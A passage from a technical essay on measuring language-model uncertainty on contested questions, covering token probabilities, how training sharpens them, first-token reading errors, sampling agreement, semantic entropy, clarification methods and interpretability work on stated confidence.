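For two of their models, Wang and Koch could get only the top five tokens from the providers. They gave any missing digit a log-probability of −100, which makes its probability effectively zero, after checking that the returned tokens covered more than 99% of the probability on digits.

Researchers who use a scale must also choose how to summarize the result. The depression study uses both the most probable point and the mean, $\sum_k k\,p_k$. Either can mislead on a contested question. If a model gives 1 and 7 a probability of 0.5 each, the mean is 4, a neutral position to which the model gives no probability. Reporting only the most probable point would omit half of the distribution.

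### What training on text makes the number estimate

A model's first and longest stage of training, pretraining, teaches it to continue text. For each token in the training text, the model incurs a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave that token. Suppose that passages like our question continue with A 60% of the time and with B otherwise. A model that gives A a probability of $c$ has an average penalty of

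$$L(c) = -0.6\ln c - 0.4\ln(1-c)$$

The penalty is lowest at $c = 0.6$, where it is 0.67, and rises to 1.85 at $c = 0.99$. Training therefore pushes the token probability towards the share of such passages that continue with A.

On factual questions, this forecast can also serve as the chance of being right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it gives its top answer a probability of 70%. It could reduce its penalty by lowering the probability of every wording of that answer. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They have only partly proved that pretraining finds these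 improvements, but their experiments suggest that it does. Text-only models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, and size made little difference.

The result concerns the reference answers in the data. In a trivia collection those answers are true, so a model that predicts them well also estimates the truth well. On a contested question, the reference answer is whatever somebody wrote, so a text-only model's probability of 0.6 is at best an estimate of how likely someone was to write that answer.

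A token probability isn't a reliable estimate of how many people hold a view, because people don't write down everything they believe. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. An opinion with a few prolific advocates could be similarly overrepresented.

### How later training turns the forecast into a choice

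Wagner and Abend illustrate the change with a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet". A model that continues text should give "are" a probability close to its frequency after those words. But if a prompt asks which word is most likely to follow, the best response is "are" every time, so its probability should be close to 1. The task has changed from estimating a distribution to choosing a response, although the model's knowledge of English is the same.

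Chat models get a lot of training in choosing responses. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good responses under the same penalty as before. The token probabilities are still forecasts at this stage, but of a narrower kind of text. Preference training then rewards whole responses. As *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes, this kind of training starts from the existing model and holds the new one close to it. In the standard version, with $\pi_0$ for the old probabilities, $r$ for the reward and $\beta$ for the strength of the pull towards the old model, the best possible new probabilities are

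$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This formula can turn a mild preference into near-certainty. Suppose the old model favors A by 60 to 40 and human raters prefer responses that choose A by 55 to 45. The usual way of converting votes to rewards gives A a reward advantage of $\ln(55/45) \approx 0.20$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of A grow by a factor of about 7.4 and its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.92. With $\beta = 0.05$, it rises to 0.99. If the raters had been evenly split, the probability would have stayed at 0.60, so preference training doesn't have to concentrate the distribution, but it amplifies any consistent preference.

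Training on verifiable rewards has a similar effect. If A has a 60% chance of being correct and the model chooses it with frequency $q$, the expected reward is $0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$. Always choosing A earns 0.60, while choosing it 60% of the time earns only 0.52. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out that a confident wrong guess also earns the same as no answer, so the model has no incentive to abstain. Contested questions have no checkable answer, so this training can affect the model's responses to them only through habits it learns on other tasks.

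Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured this narrowing after each stage of training. They asked models to choose between options with specified frequencies, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They measured error as the total variation distance between the answers and the target, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. In this example, a model that always chose A would have an error of 0.30. For OLMo 2, whose developers released the model from every stage, the average error was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after training on verifiable rewards.

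Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the chat version's larger error. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens of non-instruction text had an error of 0.168, slightly lower than the original's 0.203, whereas the chat version had an error of 0.540. When Jang and colleagues gradually applied the chat version's weight changes, the average probability of Qwen's most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95.

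The resulting gaps can be too wide to close by raising the temperature. On some targets, GPT-4o's scores for its top two tokens differed by more than 14, which makes the first over a million times as probable as the second. To turn a gap of 14 into a 70 to 30 split, the temperature $T$ would have to satisfy $14/T = \ln(0.7/0.3)$, which gives $T$ of about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

The experiment shows that a chat model can put nearly all its probability on one option when it should spread it out. A token probability of 0.99 on a moral question is therefore weak evidence that the model's training overwhelmingly supported one answer. The comparison is limited, because a request to choose at random isn't a contested question and even the text-only models were poor at it.

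Some of the concentration of probability on one token reflects only style. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examined the first token of solutions to school maths problems. The chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave one opening a probability of 0.995, but it solved almost as many problems when forced to start with a less likely one, so its probabilities mostly reflected a habit. The text-only version's probabilities reflected how well each opening worked, as its success rate fell from 70% with the most probable opening to 55% with the twentieth.

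### Should the model state the probability instead?

As with the biased coin, Wagner and Abend advise asking the model for the probability. They also consider two models that give the same birth date for a little-known person, one without hedging and the other with "I think" and "not sure". If neither has a better guess, both should produce that date every time. The token probability of the date should then be near 1 for both, and only their wording can show the difference in confidence. On this view, researchers who find that chat models' token probabilities exceed their accuracy have made a category error, because token probabilities were never supposed to match accuracy.

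Wagner and Abend call a stated probability a second-order prediction because the model predicts a distribution over outcomes rather than a single outcome. They attribute poor second-order predictions to the models' knowledge or reasoning, which more training can improve. Correcting token probabilities, by contrast, would require changing the training data or objective.

They also make an argument that applies to contested questions whether or not a true answer exists. If 60% of people favor A and the rest favor B, a model could match public opinion exactly by answering A for 60% of users and B for the rest. But each user would get a single view, stated with full conviction, and wouldn't learn that people disagree. Describing the disagreement would inform every user. I find this persuasive as an argument about what models should say, and it means that an ideal model's token probabilities needn't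 mirror public opinion.

One major advantage of token probabilities is that they don't depend on self-report. A stated probability is itself a response, produced by the same training, and the model may make it up. In a transcript in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a model is asked for the difference in probability between its top two answer choices. It reasons that it "can assign" 0.99 to one and 0.01 to the other, so it is inventing the figures rather than reporting them. By contrast, the program uses token probabilities to produce the answer. If A has a probability of 0.92 at the position of the answer letter, and the program samples at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off, about 92% of the letters it draws there will be A. Someone auditing what a chatbot tells the public about abortion or immigration needs this kind of figure.

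A chat model's token probabilities carry some information about truth, and the category-error charge also goes too far if it denies this. Real training stops short of the ideal and keeps the model close to the old one, which preserves part of the original forecast. That would explain why these probabilities help to separate right answers from wrong ones on factual questions. But on a contested question, nobody can tell how much of the 0.92 comes from the forecast and how much from the rewards.

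Wagner and Abend seem right that a chat model's token probability shouldn't be treated as the probability that a moral claim is true or as the share of people who accept it. It can measure only one of the four targets, the model's own stability, and only if researchers read it at the point where the model gives its answer.

### When the first token is not the answer

Researchers often read the probabilities at the first token of a model's reply, but the answer may not appear there. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six chat models 414 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They compared the most probable option letter at the first token with the option the model chose in its written reply. For Llama 2, the two differed 66.2% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter version and 13.3% in the 70-billion one. Refusals caused much of this, because one letter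 always has the highest probability at the first token, even if the model goes on to decline the question.

The mismatch also occurred on factual questions. On MMLU, an exam-style test with an answer key, the rates for the same two models were 51.4% and 13.2%. The larger model therefore did hardly worse on opinion questions than on factual ones. The main problem appears to be that some models don't begin their answers with a letter when asked to.

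One prompt included a sample question with the answer "C" to demonstrate the format. With this prompt, the first-token reading for the 70-billion-parameter model selected C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under a strict instruction and no example. The written answers were spread much more evenly. A researcher who read only the first token would have recorded political opinions that came mostly from the formatting example.

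In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) noticed that Llama 2 began its answers with a space and Gemma 7B usually began with "Answer:", so they also measured token probabilities at the position where the option letter normally appeared. This made the results slightly more consistent when they reworded questions or reordered options, but the written answers were even more consistent. Mistral 7B usually did start with a letter, and its written answers were no more consistent than its token probabilities.

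Newer models follow formats better, but their first tokens can still be fragile. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, tested models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families on political surveys. The models had to predict the answers of people described in the prompt, so the results don't directly concern the models' own views. The researchers presented the options with or without letters and in normal or reversed order, then measured how well the answers agreed across the four versions. Their measure, Fleiss' kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. These are the figures for models of 32 to 70 billion parameters:

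| How the researchers obtained the answer | Agreement across formats |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.27 |
| First token after "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| First token, with only valid options allowed | 0.53 |
| Written choice from a fixed list | 0.74 |
| Free written answer, classified afterward | 0.76 |

Ahnert and colleagues didn't report how often the first token contradicted the written answer in a single reply, so we can't compare their results directly with the 2024 mismatch rates. Still, a reading that changes when the options are reversed is a poor measure of an opinion. Token-probability methods also produced more invalid answers, especially with reasoning models, even though the researchers read those models' first token after the reasoning ended.

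### Reading the letter after the decision

A token probability read at the right place can still be nearly useless if the model has already made its decision. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) studied models as judges, which check a claim against a document and give a verdict with an analysis in JSON format. With GPT-4.1-mini, between 99.4% and 100% of the verdicts' token probabilities were above 0.999. On a set of general factual claims, 95% of the model's wrong verdicts also had probabilities above 0.999.

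Saturated probabilities can still be useful, since AUROC depends only on order and 0.9999 still ranks above 0.9991. But their order did little to separate right verdicts from wrong ones on three public datasets, where GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.371, 0.523 and 0.511. For three Qwen3.5 models, AUROCs ranged from 0.32 to 0.49, so wrong verdicts tended to have slightly higher probabilities than right ones. GPT-4.1-mini did better on checks from the researchers' own company, where its AUROC ranged from 0.602 for spotting exaggerated promises to 0.995 for grammar.

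Qi and colleagues attribute the saturation to the JSON format. Their design doesn't separate the format from the analysis that the model writes, and there is good reason to think that reasoning alone could have this effect. If $r$ is a chain of reasoning, the overall probability of A on question $x$ is

$$p(A \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(A \mid x, r)$$

A token probability read after one chain of reasoning $r$ gives only $p(A \mid x, r)$ for that chain, which is why the earlier promise example had 0.99 for the letter but 0.70 across 20 runs. If the reasoning ends with "so breaking the promise would be wrong", the letter A does little more than restate that conclusion. *System1-Arena* reads the probability this way for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, because the model answers after a reasoning message.

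Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked when this happens. They cut off three models' reasoning after each sentence, forced an answer, and recorded its probability. The probability usually jumped in a single step. For gpt-oss-20b on competition maths, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump typically came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Much of the later text was rechecking and hedging that barely changed the answer's probability.

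Altering the numbers in the reasoning gave similar results. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer 95% of the time when the researchers changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, but only 61% of the time when they cut the reasoning off at the jump and changed 20% of the numbers before it.

These experiments used maths, logic and science problems, and the researchers kept only cases where reasoning raised the probability by at least 0.5. The probabilities might shift more gradually when a model weighs two moral considerations. The formula still applies, because any reasoning that ends in a clear conclusion will make the matching letter very probable. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that written reasoning also sharpens a judge model's distribution over verdicts, which can make its judgements worse.

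Measuring token probabilities without letting the model reason first keeps more of the spread across possible answers. But those probabilities don't describe the answer a reasoning model gives after reasoning, which is the one its users mostly see.

### Models that expose no token probabilities

Outsiders can't get token probabilities from some leading models. Qi and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did not provide them. OpenAI's reasoning models did not provide them when reasoning was on, though GPT-5.4 did with reasoning turned off.

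When a model's token probabilities aren't available, researchers usually estimate them by sampling answers. Wang and Koch read most of their models' probabilities directly but drew 20 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4.5. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used ten answers for models without token probabilities. Samples this small often miss minority answers. An answer with a probability of 0.05 has about a 60% chance of never appearing in ten draws and about a 36% chance of never appearing in 20. A table that compares these estimates with direct readings for other models can therefore make the sampled models look more settled than they are.

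## Agreement among repeated answers when several answers are defensible

Sampling can replace token probabilities when a provider doesn't expose them, but it is also useful when they are available, because a model that reasons before answering may reach different conclusions on different runs. A token probability read at the end of one run can't show this variation. Varying answers are a warning sign when a question has one right answer, but they are harder to interpret when the question is contested. The model may be guessing, it may have learned several defensible answers, or it may be reading the question differently each time.

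### From samples to a number

The researcher asks the same question $N$ times, starting afresh each time, and groups the answers by meaning. A common rule puts two answers together if each implies the other, with a separate model judging whether they do. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" then count as one answer. If group $k$ contains $n_k$ answers, its share is $p_k = n_k/N$. Sampling agreement is the largest share, and semantic entropy is the entropy of all the shares:

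$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Some versions also use the token probabilities of the sampled answers. One in *Why Don't You Know?* replaces the $p_k$ inside the logarithm with the summed probabilities of the answers in group $k$.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, use the question of how many levels there are in Pac-Man as an example. Both 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty levels off) are valid answers. Suppose that six of ten answers give 256, three give 21 and one gives 255. Agreement is 0.6 and semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. If all ten were worded differently and the researcher didn't group them by meaning, the entropy would be 3.32 bits.

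Grouping answers is harder with opinions. In the promise example, 14 of 20 runs ended with "wrong". Suppose seven of those had added "unless the stranger is in danger". Grouping by option letter ignores the exception, so agreement is 0.70 and entropy is 0.88 bits. Separating the qualified answers from the unqualified ones lowers agreement to 0.35 and raises entropy to 1.58 bits. Both groupings are reasonable, but a reported figure means little unless the researcher says which one they used.

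### Certain on every run, divided across runs

For a model that reasons first, the overall probability of answer $a$ to question $q$, $P(a \mid q)$, is an average over all the reasoning paths $r$ it might write. In the promise example, 70% of paths ended with A and the rest with B, each at a token probability of 0.99. Each answer looked almost certain, but the overall probability of A was only 0.696.

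The entropy of the answers splits into a part within paths and a part between them:

$$H(a \mid q) = \underbrace{\sum_r P(r \mid q)\, H(a \mid q, r)}_{\text{within paths}} + \underbrace{I(a; r \mid q)}_{\text{between paths}}$$

The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on the path. Here the total entropy is 0.89 bits, of which 0.08 comes from within paths and 0.81 from between them. Reading the token probability after a single path would therefore miss about 91% of the entropy. Fixing one path and redrawing only the final letter would miss the same share, and would produce the same letter 99 times in 100. To estimate $P(a \mid q)$, each sample must include new reasoning.

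The average weights each path by how often the model writes it, so the 0.696 measures how often the model ends up at A, not how strong the case for A is. If a weak argument for A is common in the training text, the model may repeat it often and give A a large share.

### When good answers look like guesses, and guesses look settled

Suppose a question has four equally good answers and a model knows all of them. If it picks one at random each time, agreement is 0.25 and the entropy is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. A model that knows nothing and guesses among four options gets the same figures.

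The opposite failure occurs when a question leaves something out and the model makes the same assumption about it every time. Its answers then agree and the entropy is close to zero, even though someone who meant something else would need a different answer.

*Why Don't You Know?* tested both cases by writing three versions of each of 539 questions: one with a single right answer, one that asked for any of several right answers, and one with a key detail removed. The questions came from *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2025), a collection of questions with multiple answers. The table shows how well four measures identified bad answers, averaged over five models. A score of 1 means dropping the least certain answers removes all the bad ones first, and 0 means it does no better than dropping answers at random.

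| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Similarity among sampled answers | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 methods in the study had lower average scores in both harder settings, but the effect of multiple right answers varied by model. The score for semantic entropy fell from 0.743 to 0.237 for Llama 3.3 70B but rose slightly, from 0.611 to 0.640, for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper suggests that a small model may have learned only one of the right answers and keep repeating it, while a larger model has learned several and varies its answers. If so, greater knowledge can make a model look less certain. The problem has persisted in newer models. With GPT-5.6,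 the number of distinct meanings among the samples had a score of 0.340 on questions with one right answer and −0.029 on questions with several.

On underspecified questions, the models nearly always picked one reading and answered. Llama 3.1 asked for clarification or declined to answer 3.5% of the time, and the other four models did so less than 1% of the time. The prompt partly explains this, since it required a one-sentence reply containing only the answer, but it doesn't change the finding that uncertainty was typically lower for these questions than for ordinary mistakes.

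On contested questions, agreement among repeated answers can mislead whether it is low or high. When asked whether inheritance tax is fair, a model that has learned good arguments on both sides may split its answers evenly, as might a model that understood nothing. Another model may always treat the tax as taking money from the person who earned it, and never as taxing a windfall for the heir. Its answers would then agree, even though the choice between these two views is a large part of the dispute.

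### Why more samples do not settle it

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, proved that the model's distribution over answers doesn't contain enough information to tell these cases apart. They compared that distribution, $p$, with a true distribution, $p^*$, and defined the model's error as

$$\text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_k p^*_k \log_2 \frac{p^*_k}{p_k}$$

The error is zero when the two distributions match. If only one answer is right, the error is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. Entropy is then a useful guide to the error, because the right answer cannot have a high probability when the model's probability is spread out. With two options and an entropy of 0.88 bits, for instance, the top probability is 0.70, so the error is at least 0.51 bits.

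Low entropy offers a weaker guarantee, because a model can be confidently wrong. But this can't happen often if the model's average error is low. Suppose the average error is 0.2 bits and the model assigns one answer a probability of at least 99% on 80% of questions. Each mistake on those questions adds at least 6.6 bits to the total error, so such mistakes can make up at most 3% of all answers, or about 4% of the confident ones.

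These arguments fail when the true distribution is spread out. Tomov and colleagues use a true distribution of 67% Elsa and 33% Anna for the request to name a princess in *Frozen*. A model that matches this distribution has an entropy of 0.91 bits and no error. A model that gives Elsa 99% has an entropy of only 0.08 bits but an error of 1.29 bits, so it looks more certain but is less accurate.

In general, no formula that uses only the model's distribution over $K$ answers can determine that distribution's error. The true distribution could be identical to the model's, making the error zero. It could also put all its weight on the answer to which the model gives the lowest probability. That probability is at most $1/K$, so the error would be at least $\log_2 K$ bits. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of the model's distribution but provides no new information about the true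 one.

To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated true distributions by counting how often English Wikipedia supports each answer, which gave counts of 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna. They did this for 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions. For comparison, they used TriviaQA questions, which have one right answer. They used three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in a text-only and a chat version. The scores below are the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty had the larger error, so 0.5 is chance.

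| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Disagreement among three different models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear regression on the model's internal state | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

One method designed for questions with several answers tests whether the model changes its answer after seeing other answers in the prompt. It did no better than semantic entropy. On the most ambiguous questions, many methods scored below 0.5, meaning that higher uncertainty tended to go with smaller errors.

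The seriousness of this collapse depends on the target. A model that always answers "oxygen" when asked for one component of the fire triangle is right every time, but it has a large error in the Wikipedia experiment because Wikipedia supports heat and fuel about as often. When *Why Don't You Know?* scored answers as right or wrong, semantic entropy got worse but remained useful. I would therefore not conclude from the Wikipedia experiment that sampling is almost worthless whenever a question has several answers. The proof doesn't depend on Wikipedia, though, and it applies directly if the target is the share of people who hold each view. A 70 to 30 split in a model's answers could match public opinion or be far from it, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

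Scoring answers as right or wrong also causes problems on contested questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues included yes-or-no questions on which the evidence conflicts, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" They counted both answers as correct, so all five models scored 100% on these questions. For Qwen3 14B, semantic entropy alone scored 0.086 at predicting errors across the whole set, on the same scale as in *Why Don't You Know?* When the researchers also gave the error predictor the true label for whether the evidence conflicted, the score rose to 0.968. But any answer to a question labeled as having conflicting evidence counts as correct, so the improvement doesn't show that the predictor can recognize a bad answer to such a question.

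The approach is more informative on ordinary ambiguous questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a second predictor to estimate how likely a question was to be ambiguous, and used that estimate to adjust the error prediction. On AmbigQA, this raised the score for semantic entropy with Qwen3 from 0.421 to 0.513. In the Pac-Man example, the predicted chance of error fell from 73.8% to nearly zero. The ambiguity predictor was only moderately good, with an AUROC of about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on the questions with conflicting evidence.

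### Varying the question instead of the answer

Another way to get the missing information is to change the question. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have a model write several clarifications, such as "'This country' refers to the US" for a question about the president of "this country". The model answers under each clarification $c$, and the entropy of the combined answers splits as it did for reasoning paths:

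$$H(a \mid q) = \underbrace{I(a; c \mid q)}_{\text{from the ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\sum_c P(c \mid q)\, H(a \mid q, c)}_{\text{left over}}$$

Suppose a moderator asks whether a post is harmful, and the model's answers split evenly between yes and no. If "harmful" means emotionally harmful, the model answers yes 95% of the time. If it means physically harmful, the model answers yes 5% of the time. With equal weight on the two readings, the total entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.71 comes from the ambiguity and 0.29 remains once the meaning is specified. A second model that splits evenly under both readings also has a total of 1 bit, but all of it remains after clarification. Repeated answers to the original question can't distinguish the two models, but answers to clarified versions can.

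The remaining variation is harder to interpret. Hou and colleagues attribute it to the model's lack of knowledge, on the assumption that ambiguity in the question is the only other source of variation. This assumption often fails for contested questions. Careful judges can disagree about a borderline post even when they agree on what "harmful" means. A clear moral question may have no missing detail to supply, so the method would count all the variation in a model's answers as ignorance.

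Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, argue that ambiguity also depends on the model. The question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but it is not ambiguous for a model that has information about only one of the films. Their method, CircleClar, prompts the model several times to list every plausible answer, then has it write a clarified question for each. The model answers each clarified question several times, and CircleClar keeps the original answer only if the model reliably repeats it.

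To score CircleClar, Tang and colleagues defined a model's true set of answers as those it reliably gave when they supplied the right clarification. CircleClar recovered these sets best in seven of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Most earlier ambiguity scores were close to chance at identifying which questions were ambiguous for a given model.

On 100 carefully checked questions, Tang and colleagues compared sampling 50 separate answers with asking once for a list of all plausible answers. They scored both methods with F1, which rewards finding valid answers and penalizes including invalid ones. A perfect score is 100.

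| Model | 50 separate answers | One request for a list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 33.1 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 43.6 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 55.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.8 | 68.5 |

Repeated sampling did better than asking for a list of answers with the two Qwen models, and worse with the two GPT models. This suggests that asking a strong model to list the defensible answers may take less compute than sampling and find more of them. But a list doesn't show which answer the model would usually give.

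Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, object to using answers at all when the aim is to detect ambiguity. If each reading has its own answer, the answers only repeat what the readings already show. In other cases they mislead:

- Different readings can lead to the same answer, which hides the ambiguity. The "tallest building in the world" could be the one with the highest tip or the one with the highest occupied floor, and the same building may win on both. A model that doesn't know the answers may also repeat one guess under every reading.
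- Two wordings of the same reading can get different answers, which creates apparent ambiguity where there is none.

Nahum and colleagues instead generate clarifications, merge those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy of the resulting set of readings. A model can also estimate how likely each reading is. Across three benchmarks, the method detected ambiguous questions with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers, and generated 4 to 26 times fewer tokens. The advantage in AUROC came mostly from requests to search a database and questions about images. On AmbigQA, the best versions of the two approaches scored about the same, 0.670 and 0.667. The reduction in tokens is convincing, but neither approach detects ambiguity well.

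In another test, Nahum and colleagues kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered them. On AmbigQA, switching to a smaller model from the same family lowered the AUROC of the answer-based methods by up to 4.2 points, even though the questions were no less ambiguous. This supports their claim that answers reflect both the ambiguity of the question and the limits of the model. Tang and colleagues, however, want a measure that depends on the model, because a model can act only on alternatives it knows. I would look at the readings to decide whether the word "harmful" needs defining, but one has to look at a particular chatbot's answers to find out whether the choice of reading changes what it tells people.

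The objection seems particularly strong for contested questions because chat models often have a stock reply to them. If a model answers "reasonable people disagree" no matter which definition of fairness it is given, an answer-based method will detect no ambiguity in "fair".

### What the samples contain besides a score

The best argument for sampling is that it exposes variation that isn't apparent from a single answer. Someone who asks the promise question once may get a confident essay ending in A, with no sign that six of 20 runs end in B. The reasons in the different answers can also help explain the variation. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Robert Borden and noted that he served until July, while others named Arthur Meighen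 and noted that he took office in July. The model had the relevant facts, but the question was ambiguous about which part of 1920 was meant.

In another example, ten answers about the energy changes in a flashlight split evenly between starting with electrical energy and starting with chemical energy, which pointed to confusion about what a battery stores. Nan and colleagues automated this kind of diagnosis by giving ten answers to a second model and asking whether the cause was an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both. When they clarified the questions, uncertainty fell sharply for those the second model had labelled ambiguous but changed little for those where it had attributed the uncertainty to missing knowledge.

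A similar reading of repeated answers to a contested question could show whether they differ on a prediction, the meaning of a word or the weight given to a value. Answers about banning cars from a city center might split over whether shops would lose customers, or over whether convenience matters more than clean air. Semantic entropy would be the same in both cases. This use of sampling doesn't require the share of runs giving each answer to match the share of people who hold that view, which only a survey can check.

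Sampling can't reveal a bias that affects every run. *Position* (2026) argues that most current methods measure the internal consistency of a model's answers rather than their correctness, so they miss mistakes the model makes every time. A one-sided view of a moral question can appear in every sample, just as a false fact can. Clarifications don't fully solve this, because a model that writes its own clarifications may leave out the reading it always overlooks.

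Agreement among 20 runs is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among 20 people who thought about the question separately. As the earlier calculation showed, preference training can turn a mild lean toward A into a 0.99 probability of answering A, which gives about an 82% chance that all 20 runs answer A.

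## Where a stated confidence comes from and what it reports

Researchers get token probability and sampling agreement by observing a model as it answers, but they get stated confidence by asking the model, which generates a figure such as "85%" as it would any other text. That figure may come from the model evaluating its answer, or the model may have learned that people answering such questions usually sound about 85% sure. Researchers have begun to look inside models to find out which explanation is more accurate.

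### From the answer to the number

A language model processes text in layers. At every layer it holds an activation, which is a long list of numbers, for each token. It updates each token's activation using those of earlier tokens, but not later ones.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used this one-way flow in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to find out when a model computes its confidence. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Their prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break, a request to choose one of ten confidence classes, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its choice. If the model computes its confidence only when asked, the line break should hold no usable confidence signal, because the request comes after it.

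They ran five kinds of experiment:

- **Steering:** They added a pattern typical of high or low confidence to a single activation. At the line break, this raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon it worked later, in layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break it did nothing.
- **Patching:** They overwrote the answer's tokens with averages, which drove stated confidence down to the lowest class. Restoring only the original line-break activation brought back part of the lost confidence.
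- **Noising:** They replaced the line-break activation with an average one, which partly disrupted the ratings.
- **Swapping:** They moved the line-break activation from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer on the page were the same.
- **Blocking:** They stopped the final colon from reading the line break, which changed up to 21% of the ratings. Stopping it from reading the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

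So the model seems to form a kind of confidence rating as it finishes its answer and to retrieve it when asked. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller model and in a reasoning model. They regard retrieval as the main route, but not the only one. Blocking the link left about four in five ratings unchanged, which supports their view that there are other routes. With the longer ten-class prompt, blocking the same link had no effect, perhaps because the signal travelled through the hundred or so tokens in between.

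The stored rating reflects more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break activation explained 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, didn't change the ratings. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

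The results don't quite support that conclusion. The 38% measures how well the activation predicts what the model will *say*, so a general tendency to sound sure about certain topics would count towards it. The activation also contains information about correctness, but the stated classes had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The model appears to judge its answer separately, but on these questions that judgement was no better than the token probabilities.

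### Why the number comes out too high

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that inflate stated confidence. They asked two 3-billion-parameter models factual questions, then asked how confident they were from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it in the prompt with the right one, kept everything else the same, and measured how the model's preference for high numbers over low ones changed.

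Showing the model the right answer sometimes raised its confidence and sometimes made little difference. Zhao and colleagues focused on a third group of cases, where the model was confidently wrong and became much less confident when shown the right answer. They traced the difference to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. The 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, reproduced at least about 70% of the effect on their own. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. Largely the same components appeared on all three question sets.

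Neutralizing the top ten components in Llama 3.2 reduced its ECE on one question set from 0.570 to 0.018. The Brier score afterward was 0.161. A model that was right 20% of the time would get almost the same Brier score, 0.160, and an ECE of zero by stating 20% confidence for every answer. Reducing inflated confidence can therefore bring average confidence in line with accuracy without helping the user tell good answers from bad ones.

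### Accuracy and stated confidence as separate signals

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked whether the signal behind a model's stated confidence is the same as the model's information about its own accuracy. They had models of 7 to 8 billion parameters attempt each question 50 times and trained a linear predictor to estimate the success rate from the activations. For Qwen2.5 7B, the estimates correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate. They trained a second predictor to estimate the confidence the model stated when asked to rate itself without answering.

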